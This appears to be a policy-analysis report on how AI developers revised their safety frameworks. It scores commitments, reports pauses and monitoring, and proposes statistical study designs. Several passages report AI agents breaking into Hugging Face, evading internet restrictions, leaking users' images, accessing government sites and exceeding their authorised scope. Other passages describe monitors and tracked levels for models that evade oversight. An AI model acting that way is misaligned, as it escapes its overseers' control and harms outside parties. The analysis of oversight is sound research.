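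Anthropic replaced the requirement with a system designed to allow monitoring while protecting customers' privacy, so safety may not have suffered. This was probably the project Anthropic had in mind in May. If so, it never set a public target for the demanding part of the work, and it could change course without loosening anything in the Roadmap.

Two of the five goals therefore constrained Anthropic to some extent, and it changed both. None of the five could have stopped a release, because the only penalty Anthropic set for missing a goal was having to admit it. The duty to maintain a Roadmap scores 1. If a coder treated the goals themselves as commitments, the automated jailbreak system would score at most 2, because Anthropic might have built it without a public goal.

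### What a cheap promise can still achieve

Even when a developer gives up nothing by making a promise, readers can compare its later conduct with that promise. We know that Anthropic's alignment testing fell short of its plans because the company published those plans and then graded itself against them. Without the Roadmap, the public would probably not have learned of the shortfall.

Promises that are easy to keep can also create legal risk under SB 53, depending on which document contains them. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements beyond the scope of its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so adding a sentence to the policy may carry less risk of a fine than adding the same sentence to its compliance framework.

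Promises can also spread to other companies. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within months. Williams and Freund describe such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. A voluntary promise that was easy to make in 2023 can therefore become a duty for a whole industry, including companies that would not have made it themselves.

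Finally, models can approach a seemingly distant threshold sooner than expected. In March 2025 Anthropic made AI R&D-4, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, a separate threshold. It could rule out that a model had reached this threshold by showing that the model failed a simpler test, completing a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Little more than ten months later, Anthropic found the threshold increasingly hard to rule out.

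Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. Its older ASL-3 promise, first made in 2023, also concerned models that did not yet exist. Anthropic narrowed that promise's security standard but did put the safeguards in place, and they required far more of the company than the written case that AI R&D-4 would have added.

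## Costly tightenings near live thresholds

In 2026, OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Google raised the security it recommends for dangerous models, and Anthropic delayed its next model and gave outside evaluators access to its work. If developers tightened commitments only where it was easy, they would seldom take on burdensome safeguards like these when a dangerous capability is close. The table below scores each step for added cost on the 0-to-3 scale.

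| Developer and date | Step | Added cost | Was the threshold live? | Did the framework change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 | Constant monitoring of its most capable models | 2 | Yes | No known revision |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 | A pause of about two weeks in some training | 2 | Yes | No known revision |
| OpenAI, Sept 2026 | A pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | 2 or 3 | Yes | No known revision |
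| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | 2 or 3 | Yes | No known revision |
| Google, Apr 2026 | Security level 2+ | Unknown, at most 2 | Alert only, for chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| Google, Apr 2026 | Tracked capability levels | 1 | Probably, for chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| Anthropic, from Sept 2026 | Embedded evaluators | At most 2 | Yes | No known revision |
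| Anthropic, Nov 2026 | A delay of at least six weeks to its next model | 3 | Yes | No known revision |
| Anthropic, Nov 2026 | A 14-day wait before new models help build later ones | 2 | Yes | No known revision |

Google wrote its two steps into its framework, and both may have placed little burden on the company. No framework is known to contain any of the clearly burdensome steps.

### OpenAI after the breach

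OpenAI's new monitoring has the best-measured overhead. According to Constantin, it adds roughly 20% to the computing power that a workload needs. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and use of tools (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI wants the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks) on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Since 7 August, the monitoring has also applied to every use of Astra with tools.

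With a 20% overhead, a training run that used to need 100 units of computing power needs 120, so OpenAI can do about 17% less of the monitored work if it has a fixed number of chips. The company-wide loss is smaller because the rule doesn't cover everything. If the monitored workloads used half of OpenAI's computing power before the change, the overhead would be about 10% of the total. Most of this overhead appears to be new. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

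OpenAI also lost time when it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported the next day that it was unclear whether the pause had ended. But Techkoll reported in mid-November that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company had probably resumed at least some evaluations by then.

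GPT-6.2 also helps to estimate how long customers waited because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 to the public in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If GPT-6.2 took its place on 17 November, customers waited between 17 and 47 days, depending on the planned October date. That range falls on both sides of the scale's 30-day cutoff, so the score could be 2 or 3.

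In November OpenAI also described a safety review at each stage, from research through internal use to outside release. These reviews and the ban on live internet access during frontier training must take staff time, but there is no public figure for how much.

OpenAI may have incurred some of these costs because it was keeping its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. On 7 August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra had reached that threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until the work met stricter security controls, which was earlier than the text strictly required. If OpenAI paused in order to comply, it kept a promise that scores 3 for bindingness, which is evidence against the loosening half of the claim. But because of the breach, OpenAI had also paused other frontier workloads that could run code or reach the internet, so it might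 have stopped work on Astra even without the framework.

### A rewrite announced but not yet published

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it was not known to have published a new version by the start of December. It still relied on the April 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Its measures after the breach are therefore changes in practice, and OpenAI could drop the monitoring without revising a public commitment.

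The essay of 30 November doesn't fill the gap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The essay leaves open who would enforce this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. If the company built its next framework on this measure, a coder would find it harder to tell when a threshold was live.

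Changes of practice that count in OpenAI's favour should be weighed against any that go the other way. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the breach, OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders often learn about cuts to safeguards only through leaks, whereas companies announce new safeguards themselves.

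### What Google's level 2+ adds

Google's revision of April 2026 did change the text. Earlier versions recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that reached a critical level for misuse. Version 3.1 recommends "2+", which adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google gives examples of what this may involve:

- teams dedicated to insider threats;
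- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs;
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries;
- a constant search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

Google was already doing some of the things on this list, which would be expensive for a company that had none of them in place. The same document describes background checks and access restrictions as "baseline controls" in its discussion of insiders who might misuse a model. Google also says it regularly tests its security by trying to break in. Fourteen months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said that some of the company's practices might already exceed the levels it recommended.

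Given these statements, 2+ probably required less new work than the list suggests. They don't establish that Google met the whole standard, because the company has not said which measures protected which models. The score is therefore unknown, but at most 2. A coder could settle it with a dated audit from early 2026, or with job advertisements showing that Google began to build an insider-threat team only after the revision. The coder would also have to exclude any security measures that the EU's Code already required.

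Google's reasoning suggests that it chose a security level it could meet without slowing innovation too much. It rejected higher security for models that help with cyberattacks because the "costs to innovation" were probably not warranted, and it argued similarly about manipulation. It does recommend the much stricter level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of Google's researchers, even if the security substantially hinders innovation, but says that the whole field must adopt that level.

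The evidence is also incomplete on whether the misuse thresholds were live. The alert that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off in August 2025 concerned only chemical and biological weapons, and later models may have come closer to the critical level. If a later model had reached that level by April, 2+ would have applied immediately, unless Google used its discretion to accept less.

### Tracked capability levels

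The same revision introduced tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones. The first covers models that create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm. The second covers models that understand their own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

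If a model reaches the first level, Google must develop safeguards, test how well they hold up and have an internal body accept the remaining risk before outside release. It doesn't have to produce a safety case, as it would at a critical level. If a model reaches the second level, Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from the riskiest uses inside the company. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

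The first level may have applied from the start, because a model close enough to severe harm to set off an alert has probably passed a threshold for lesser harm. The new level is therefore a real tightening near a live threshold, but alerts already led to a closer look and a response plan, so the extra work may be small. It scores 1. The second level could be a greater burden if it forced Google to monitor or restrict a model that its own researchers rely on.

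*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, supports both the new levels and the stronger security. It criticises the framework for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm, and for its vague definition of undermining human control. The framework also doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. A company with this much room for judgement can keep the burden of a new level low by deciding that no model has reached it, or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

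### Anthropic lets evaluators in

Evaluators embedded at Anthropic gained access to information the company would normally keep secret. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and in November it published findings on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

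METR also criticised Anthropic's public account. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, just under Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. The public wording therefore made the company look further from the threshold than the private figures did. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

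Publishing such a finding exposed Anthropic to criticism two weeks before it sold shares to the public. But investors might also have welcomed evidence that Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, alleges that the company privately tells investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. If he is right, part of METR's warning also helped promote Anthropic to investors.

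The access also fell short of the promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the pledge excellent but says evaluators did not get full employee-like access, because companies still want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some of the evidence with readers, including forecasts for future models. The company said it had redacted information that could help other developers go faster.

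Anthropic had already said in its framework that it would aim to have outsiders review its Risk Reports, so some of METR's work overlaps with an existing commitment. The broader access was new, but no revision is known to require it, so Anthropic could withdraw it without changing its framework.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic used its stock-market filings to declare that it had met its automated-research threshold. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had decided the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Two days later, according to Zinner, Anthropic had not announced this separately in its newsroom or on its policy page.

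Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all its researchers, which is one of the policy's two tests. It relied on the other test, a doubling of progress, which the policy allows it to "observe or expect". Anthropic could therefore treat the threshold as met even though it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met it.

Allowing expectations is sensible because benchmarks show that progress has doubled only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic also admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But readers can't check Anthropic's forecast, because it does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

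The determination also affects the score for July's rewording of the threshold, in which Anthropic made the test harder. Anthropic met the new test 125 days later, outside the 90-day window but inside the 180-day one, so with hindsight the rewording should have a bindingness score of 2.

Meeting the threshold activates several plans in the policy. Anthropic intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and Risk Reports that describe its progress. It planned to outperform outside hackers at finding jailbreaks too, but this added nothing in November because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks that goal as completed a month before the determination. Comprehensive recording could be expensive, but there is no public evidence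 of how much of the system Anthropic had already built.

The policy's conditional duty to delay is less certain to apply, since the filing said only that the company was evaluating the implications. It is also unclear whether the determination triggers an outside review of Risk Reports, because Anthropic has not said that any of its released models is past the threshold.

The steps that slowed Anthropic's own development and releases came on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said the postponement freed staff for security work and helped Anthropic find and fix more than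 18,000 security issues. He promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. A postponement of at least six weeks scores 3.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Suppose each new model takes 60 days to help produce its successor. If the wait adds its full length, the cycle becomes 74 days, which slows it by about a fifth. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, which would stretch the same cycle to between 120 and 150 days. Anthropic has therefore adopted on its own only a small part of the wait it wants for everyone, although Amodei said the company may lengthen it.

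In February, Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause partly by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Nine months later, it slowed down alone. The argument and the delay are compatible, since a company might withstand a delay of six weeks but not the years that Karnofsky feared. Still, the delay shows that Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses.

Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and no revision of the policy is known to have required it. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) reported only that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over AI development.

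### When doing nothing becomes expensive

A defender of the claim could reply that these steps were cheap after all, because public failures and legal pressure had made doing nothing more expensive. A company whose agents have attacked another business risks lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so pausing for two weeks may cost it less than carrying on.

The reply fits OpenAI well. Its August measures addressed the weaknesses that the breach exposed, and the September pause followed further incidents. Webtekno reports that an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. It also reports unauthorised access to government websites.

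For Anthropic the evidence is mixed. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. But the company was under other pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes his September essay, which argued for embedded evaluators, as a response to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic in a statement the day before the company's shares began trading. Securities law may also explain why the threshold determination appeared in a prospectus, since a company selling shares must not mislead investors about its risks.

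Selling shares also creates pressure in the other direction. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) cites legal experts who said the demands of a public company could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after the listing. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not obviously see the delay as a serious loss, though the price may have risen for other reasons.

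The reply's main weakness is that it can explain away any costly tightening. Suppose a pause costs a company $500 million, but carrying on would have cost it $700 million in fines and lost contracts. The pause leaves the company $200 million better off. Outsiders can seldom estimate what carrying on would have cost. If they infer it from the fact that the company paused, every voluntary safeguard becomes cheap by definition, because the company would not otherwise have chosen it, and no evidence could count against the claim that developers tighten commitments where it is cheap.

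The added-cost scale avoids this by subtracting only the cost of existing practice and of legal duties already in force. Fear of a future law or bad publicity may explain why a company accepted a cost, but the company still bears it. On that basis, OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's delay were expensive, so the reply is not an adequate defense of the claim that developers adopt only cheap safeguards.

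Developers may instead accept expensive safeguards when outside pressure is strong. To test this, researchers could rate the pressure on each company before looking at what it did, using the number and severity of disclosed incidents, open investigations and bills close to passing. If the claim is right, companies under little pressure should rarely adopt expensive safeguards, and companies that adopt them under pressure should tend to drop them when attention fades. Google's April revision was the only update to its framework that came without a press release, so publicity is an unlikely motive. But the revision may also have cost Google too little to test the claim. A better test would be whether OpenAI still spends 20% more on monitored workloads after a year without an incident.

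The original claim is about published frameworks, and none of these costly steps is known to have entered one, so they don't yet contradict it. But a careless coding rule could permanently prevent such steps from counting against the claim. If OpenAI's next framework requires the monitoring, a coder who uses current practice as the baseline would score the addition 0. A company that introduced a costly safeguard quickly and added it to its framework later would then never count as having made a costly tightening.

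That baseline is reasonable for a practice a company has followed for years, but OpenAI announced the monitoring and the rewrite on the same day, as parts of one response. A coder should therefore compare the new text with OpenAI's practice before July and report that score alongside the usual one. If OpenAI writes that it "will" monitor all training of models above a stated capability, the addition would score 2 and count against the tightening half of the claim. If it writes that it "may" monitor where appropriate, it will have started costly monitoring without committing to continue it.

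## Counting the cases and testing rival explanations

The table below lists the loosenings and tightenings scored so far and adds two steps from November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general releases so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Both steps appear to change only the companies' practices.

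Each row has either a bindingness score, which describes the old promise, or an added cost score, which describes the new one. High confidence means that the public record is enough to determine the score. Low confidence means that a disputed reading, a missing fact or hindsight could change how the case counts.

| Developer | Date | Change | Direction | Bindingness | Added cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
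| Anthropic | Oct 2024 | Pausing when safeguards lag | Loosening | 0 | – | High |
| Anthropic | Oct 2024 | Evaluations every three months | Loosening | 3 | – | High |
| Anthropic | Oct 2024 | 6x safety margin | Loosening | 3 | – | High |
| Anthropic | Oct 2024 | Two ASL-2 protections | Loosening | 1 | – | Medium |
| Anthropic | Oct 2024 | ASL-3 for self-replicating models | Loosening | Unknown | – | – |
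| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | Tests for the next safety level | Loosening | 1 | – | Medium |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Protection against insiders | Loosening | 2 | – | Low |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Pausing and security against states | Loosening | 1 | – | Medium |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Written case on misalignment | Loosening | 0 or 2 | – | Low |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | List of capabilities to investigate | Loosening | 0 | – | Medium |
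| Anthropic | May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold | Loosening | 1 | – | Medium |
| Anthropic | Jul 2026 | Automated-research threshold | Loosening | 1 (2 in hindsight) | – | Low |
| Anthropic | Jul 2026 | Two rules on Risk Reports | Loosening | 2 | – | Medium |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Limits on persuasive models | Loosening | 0 | – | High |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Fixed risk ceiling | Loosening | 1 | – | Medium |
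| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Full safeguards whatever rivals do | Loosening | 1 | – | Medium |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Testing of derived models | Loosening | 1 | – | Medium |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Outside access and audits | Loosening | 1 | – | Low |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Two biological triggers | Loosening | Unknown | – | – |
| Google | Sep 2025 | Automated-research threshold | Loosening | Unknown | – | – |
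| Google | Sep 2025 | Deployment rules at critical levels | Loosening | 2 | – | Low |
| Meta | Apr 2026 | "Do not release" | Loosening | 0 or 2 | – | Low |
| Meta | Apr 2026 | "Stop" | Loosening | 0 | – | High |
| xAI | Aug 2025 | Outside testing of safeguards | Loosening | Unknown | – | – |
| xAI | Jun 2026 | Limit on dishonesty | Loosening | Unknown | – | – |
| Naver | Jul 2026 | Quarterly evaluations | Loosening | Unknown | – | – |
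| Microsoft | Feb 2026 | Six-monthly framework review | Loosening | Unknown | – | – |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | State weapons threshold | Tightening | – | 1 | Medium |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Research Categories | Tightening | – | 1 | Medium |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Publishing test findings | Tightening | – | 0 | High |
| Google | Sep 2025 | Manipulation threshold | Tightening | – | Unknown | – |
| Google | Sep 2025 | Safety cases for internal use | Tightening | – | Unknown | – |
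| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Risk Reports | Tightening | – | 1 | Medium |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Outside review of some reports | Tightening | – | 0 | Medium |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Tightening | – | 1 | Medium |
| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Trust's power to request a review | Tightening | – | At least 1 | Low |
| Google | Apr 2026 | Security level 2+ | Tightening | – | At most 2 | Low |
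| Google | Apr 2026 | Tracked capability levels | Tightening | – | 1 | Medium |
| Meta | Apr 2026 | 57 new commitments | Tightening | – | Unknown | – |
| Anthropic | Jul 2026 | Disclosing redactions | Tightening | – | 0 | High |
| OpenAI | Aug 2026 | Constant monitoring | Practice only | – | 2 | High |
| OpenAI | Aug 2026 | Two-week training pause | Practice only | – | 2 | High |
| OpenAI | Sep 2026 | Training and evaluation pause | Practice only | – | 2 or 3 | Medium |
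| OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Practice only | – | 2 or 3 | Medium |
| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | Embedded assessors | Practice only | – | At most 2 | Low |
| Anthropic | Sep 2026 | Embedded evaluators | Practice only | – | At most 2 | Low |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Six-week delay to next model | Practice only | – | 3 | High |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | 14-day wait before models help build others | Practice only | – | 2 | Medium |
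| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Pause in general releases | Practice only | – | 2 or 3 | Medium |

A loosening fits the claim if it scores 2 or 3 for bindingness and counts against it if it scores 0. A score of 1 leaves the case undecided. A tightening fits the claim if it scores 0 or 1 for added cost and counts against it if it scores 2 or 3. All nine changes of practice are tightenings.

| Count | Fits | Counts against | Undecided or unknown |
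|---|---|---|---|
| Loosenings, as scored | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Loosenings, with doubtful codes read in the claim's favour | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Loosenings, with doubtful codes read against it | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Tightenings, as scored | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Tightenings, without changes of practice | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, with doubtful codes read against the claim | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Developers loosened binding commitments in five cases and slack ones in four, leaving out the nine loosenings that score 1. Six codes are doubtful, and changing them could produce a clear majority either way. How the nine are counted matters even more. The result is 14 to 4 in favor of the claim that developers loosen commitments where they bind if all nine count as binding, and 13 to 5 against it if they all count as slack.

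The count also isn't weighted by how much each commitment mattered. One of the five loosenings that fit the claim is a testing deadline that Anthropic missed by three days. Anthropic's promise to pause at higher thresholds, which might have stopped its work for years, is among the undecided cases.

The result for tightenings depends almost entirely on whether changes of practice count, but also on how cases were chosen for the table. Ten of the 13 textual tightenings were included because they seemed at first to demand little of the developer, and the nine changes of practice because they seemed to demand a lot. The lack of any textual addition with a confirmed cost score of 2 or 3 is slightly more informative, because a company that wrote a demanding new safeguard into its framework would have good reason to advertise it. But most of the 173 additions in Zhu's corpus have no cost score,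 and Meta's 57 share a single row of the table.

All 49 cases are prominent or unusually well documented, and Anthropic, which explains its decisions at the greatest length, made 13 of the 27 loosenings. Relying on prominent cases probably exaggerates how often the loosened commitments were binding, since critics notice a dropped promise most when a dangerous model is close. Among changes of practice, it may overrepresent tightenings, because companies announce new safeguards but rarely announce cuts. The counts therefore describe only these cases and are not estimates of how often developers loosen binding commitments or add ones that require little of them.

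### How little a small sample can prove

Even a well-chosen sample of this size would leave a lot of doubt, including when the difference between loosenings and tightenings looks large. For example, nine of 12 loosenings (75%) might concern live thresholds, compared with four of 12 tightenings (33%).

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if live thresholds had nothing to do with the direction of a change. It keeps the totals fixed, so 13 of the 24 changes concern live thresholds, and counts every way of choosing which 13. Of the 2,496,144 ways, 248,448 give a split at least as improbable as the one the researcher found, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.10. Doubling every number, to 18 of 24 and 8 of 24, would reduce *p* to about 0.008.

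Both calculations assume that the changes are independent, but changes in the same revision are not, because the same people make them at the same time, often with the same upcoming model in mind. The 27 loosenings in the table come from only 13 revisions, and six of the loosenings come from OpenAI's April 2025 revision.

A rough correction divides the number of changes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of changes in each revision and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If the 24 invented changes came from six revisions of four changes each, with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor would be 1.9 and the sample would hold about as much information as 13 independent changes.

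Zhu faced this problem when testing whether narrative accounts of a revision hide more changes than itemised ones. Three of the eight accounts were narratives, so Zhu listed all 56 ways of choosing three accounts from eight and counted how many gave a gap at least as large as the real one. Under an earlier set of codes, this method gave *p* = 0.071, while a Fisher test that treated every change as independent gave *p* = 0.041. Only the Fisher result was significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. After Zhu corrected the codes, neither result was.

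### A stronger design

A better study would sample commitments instead of changes. The researcher would list every commitment in every superseded version, including the versions that Zhu did not trace, and draw a random sample from each revision. The sampled commitments that the developer left unchanged would serve as the comparison group.

The sample has to be large because binding commitments are probably rare. Suppose that 15% of commitments are binding and that developers loosen 40% of the rest. A sample of 200 would contain about 30 binding commitments, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if developers loosened about 67% or more of them. Scoring all 536 commitments in Zhu's pairs would lower that threshold to about 57%. Dependence among commitments in the same revision would raise both thresholds, so scoring the whole list is worthwhile if resources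 allow.

Coders should not know the direction of a change. When they rate bindingness, the researcher can ensure this by hiding the new text. This is harder when they rate cost, because they have to see both versions to judge the difference. The researcher could label the two wordings A and B in random order, remove the company's name, and ask what each would require given the company's practice at the time. Some coders will still recognise a famous passage, and they should report when they do.

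The researcher should also publish the rules before anyone scores a case, including the length of the release window, how to count a score of 1, and what to do with unknowns. Meta released its next High model 93 days after its revision, and Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met 125 days after rewording it, so someone who chose the window afterwards could include or exclude either case. Zhu fixed the final codebook only after the first round of coding had raised six questions about the rules. That is reasonable when building a new measure, and Zhu released the earlier codes so that readers could check how the changes affected the results, but a test of a disputed claim should fix its rules before coding starts.

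The researcher could test whether chance explains the results by repeatedly shuffling which commitments in each revision are labelled as loosened, while keeping the number loosened fixed. If the shuffles seldom produced a gap in loosening rates between binding and slack commitments as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Shuffling whole sections together would account for developers editing neighbouring passages as a group.

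OpenAI has not finished the rewrite that Constantin reported in August, so researchers could still score every commitment in the April 2025 version and lock the scores before the replacement appears. The new wording could then not influence the scoring. One revision would not settle the question, but it would be a fairer test than any past revision.

### What the rival explanations predict

Developers might produce the same pattern of revisions for other reasons. To compare those reasons fairly, each needs a prediction of its own.

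| Explanation | Which commitments change | In which direction |
|---|---|---|
| Developers loosen what binds | Binding ones | Looser |
| Learning | Vague or untried ones, when a developer first applies them | Either, depending on what it learns |
| Legal duty | Those that overlap with a new law | Towards the legal text |
| Attention | Those the developer is currently using | Either |
| Competition | Those that differ from rivals' commitments | Towards rivals' terms |
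| Public failure | Those related to the incident | Tighter, soon afterwards |

Learning is a plausible explanation for many revisions. OpenAI wrote that its 2025 update reflected its own testing, advice from outside experts and lessons from the field. Learning explains the change to Anthropic's 6x margin well, because the company found that its techniques could not establish such a margin. It explains the change to the three-month testing interval less well, because that requirement was clear and Anthropic changed it after missing it, though the company may have learned that the deadline led to rushed work. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening unless developers publish changelogs with reasons.

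If developers were only correcting mistakes, we might expect them to find some promises too weak and others too strict. Zhu's ratio of three loosenings to one strengthening is therefore mild evidence that they were not only correcting mistakes. But Zhu notes that no theory predicts equal numbers. Companies writing the first documents of their kind may also have promised too much.

Legal duty can explain many additions but few loosenings, because a law that sets minimum requirements does not usually require a company to promise less. In Zhu's data, loosenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments (113 of 144) before SB 53 took effect and 72% (117 of 162) afterwards. That small fall could easily reflect which companies revised their frameworks in each period. Microsoft's move to yearly reviews is the clearest case of a company citing the law as a reason to do less.

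According to the attention explanation, staff notice problems in the parts of a framework they use, so they both tighten and loosen those parts more often than the rest. Google's April 2026 revision fits this explanation because it strengthened protections related to chemical and biological weapons after a model had set off the alert for them. Such changes should be unusual if developers mainly loosen commitments when models are at or near a threshold.

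Competition is part of why the claim might be true, since a promise is most burdensome when rivals have not made it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. To separate the effect of competition from that of burden in general, a researcher could compare burdensome commitments that rivals have also made with those they have not. Developers responding to competition should loosen mostly the second kind. Competition can also lead developers to tighten commitments. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own programme two months later.

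Public failure best explains OpenAI's measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems. It has since added more barriers around its research systems, and teams of its strongest models regularly try to break through them. But public failure doesn't explain why developers loosen commitments, and it explains Anthropic's delay less well, because Anthropic said that no incident had caused it.

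### Why binding commitments that stay the same matter

Data on changes alone may not be enough to tell these explanations apart. For example, a framework might have 80 slack commitments and 20 binding ones. The figures below are invented.

| Commitments | Loosened | Tightened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 slack ones | 20 (25%) | 16 (20%) | 44 (55%) |
| 20 binding ones, if developers loosen what binds | 10 (50%) | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) |
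| 20 binding ones, if developers revise what they use | 10 (50%) | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) |

In both scenarios, the developer loosens binding commitments at twice the rate of slack ones. In the attention scenario, it also tightens binding commitments at twice the usual rate and leaves very few unchanged. A researcher who looked only at loosenings would miss this difference and think that both scenarios supported the claim.

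Unchanged commitments can also help test the learning explanation. A researcher could divide binding commitments into clear and vague ones. If developers revise mainly because they learn that the wording is unclear, most of the clear commitments should stay unchanged. If they revise to escape a burden, they should loosen clear commitments about as often as vague ones, or more often, since it is easier to reinterpret a vague promise instead of changing it.

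OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is the best current example of a commitment that has stayed unchanged under pressure. OpenAI applied it to Astra in September, 17 months after writing it. In November, OpenAI rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company released that model, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved customers of its specialist security programme.

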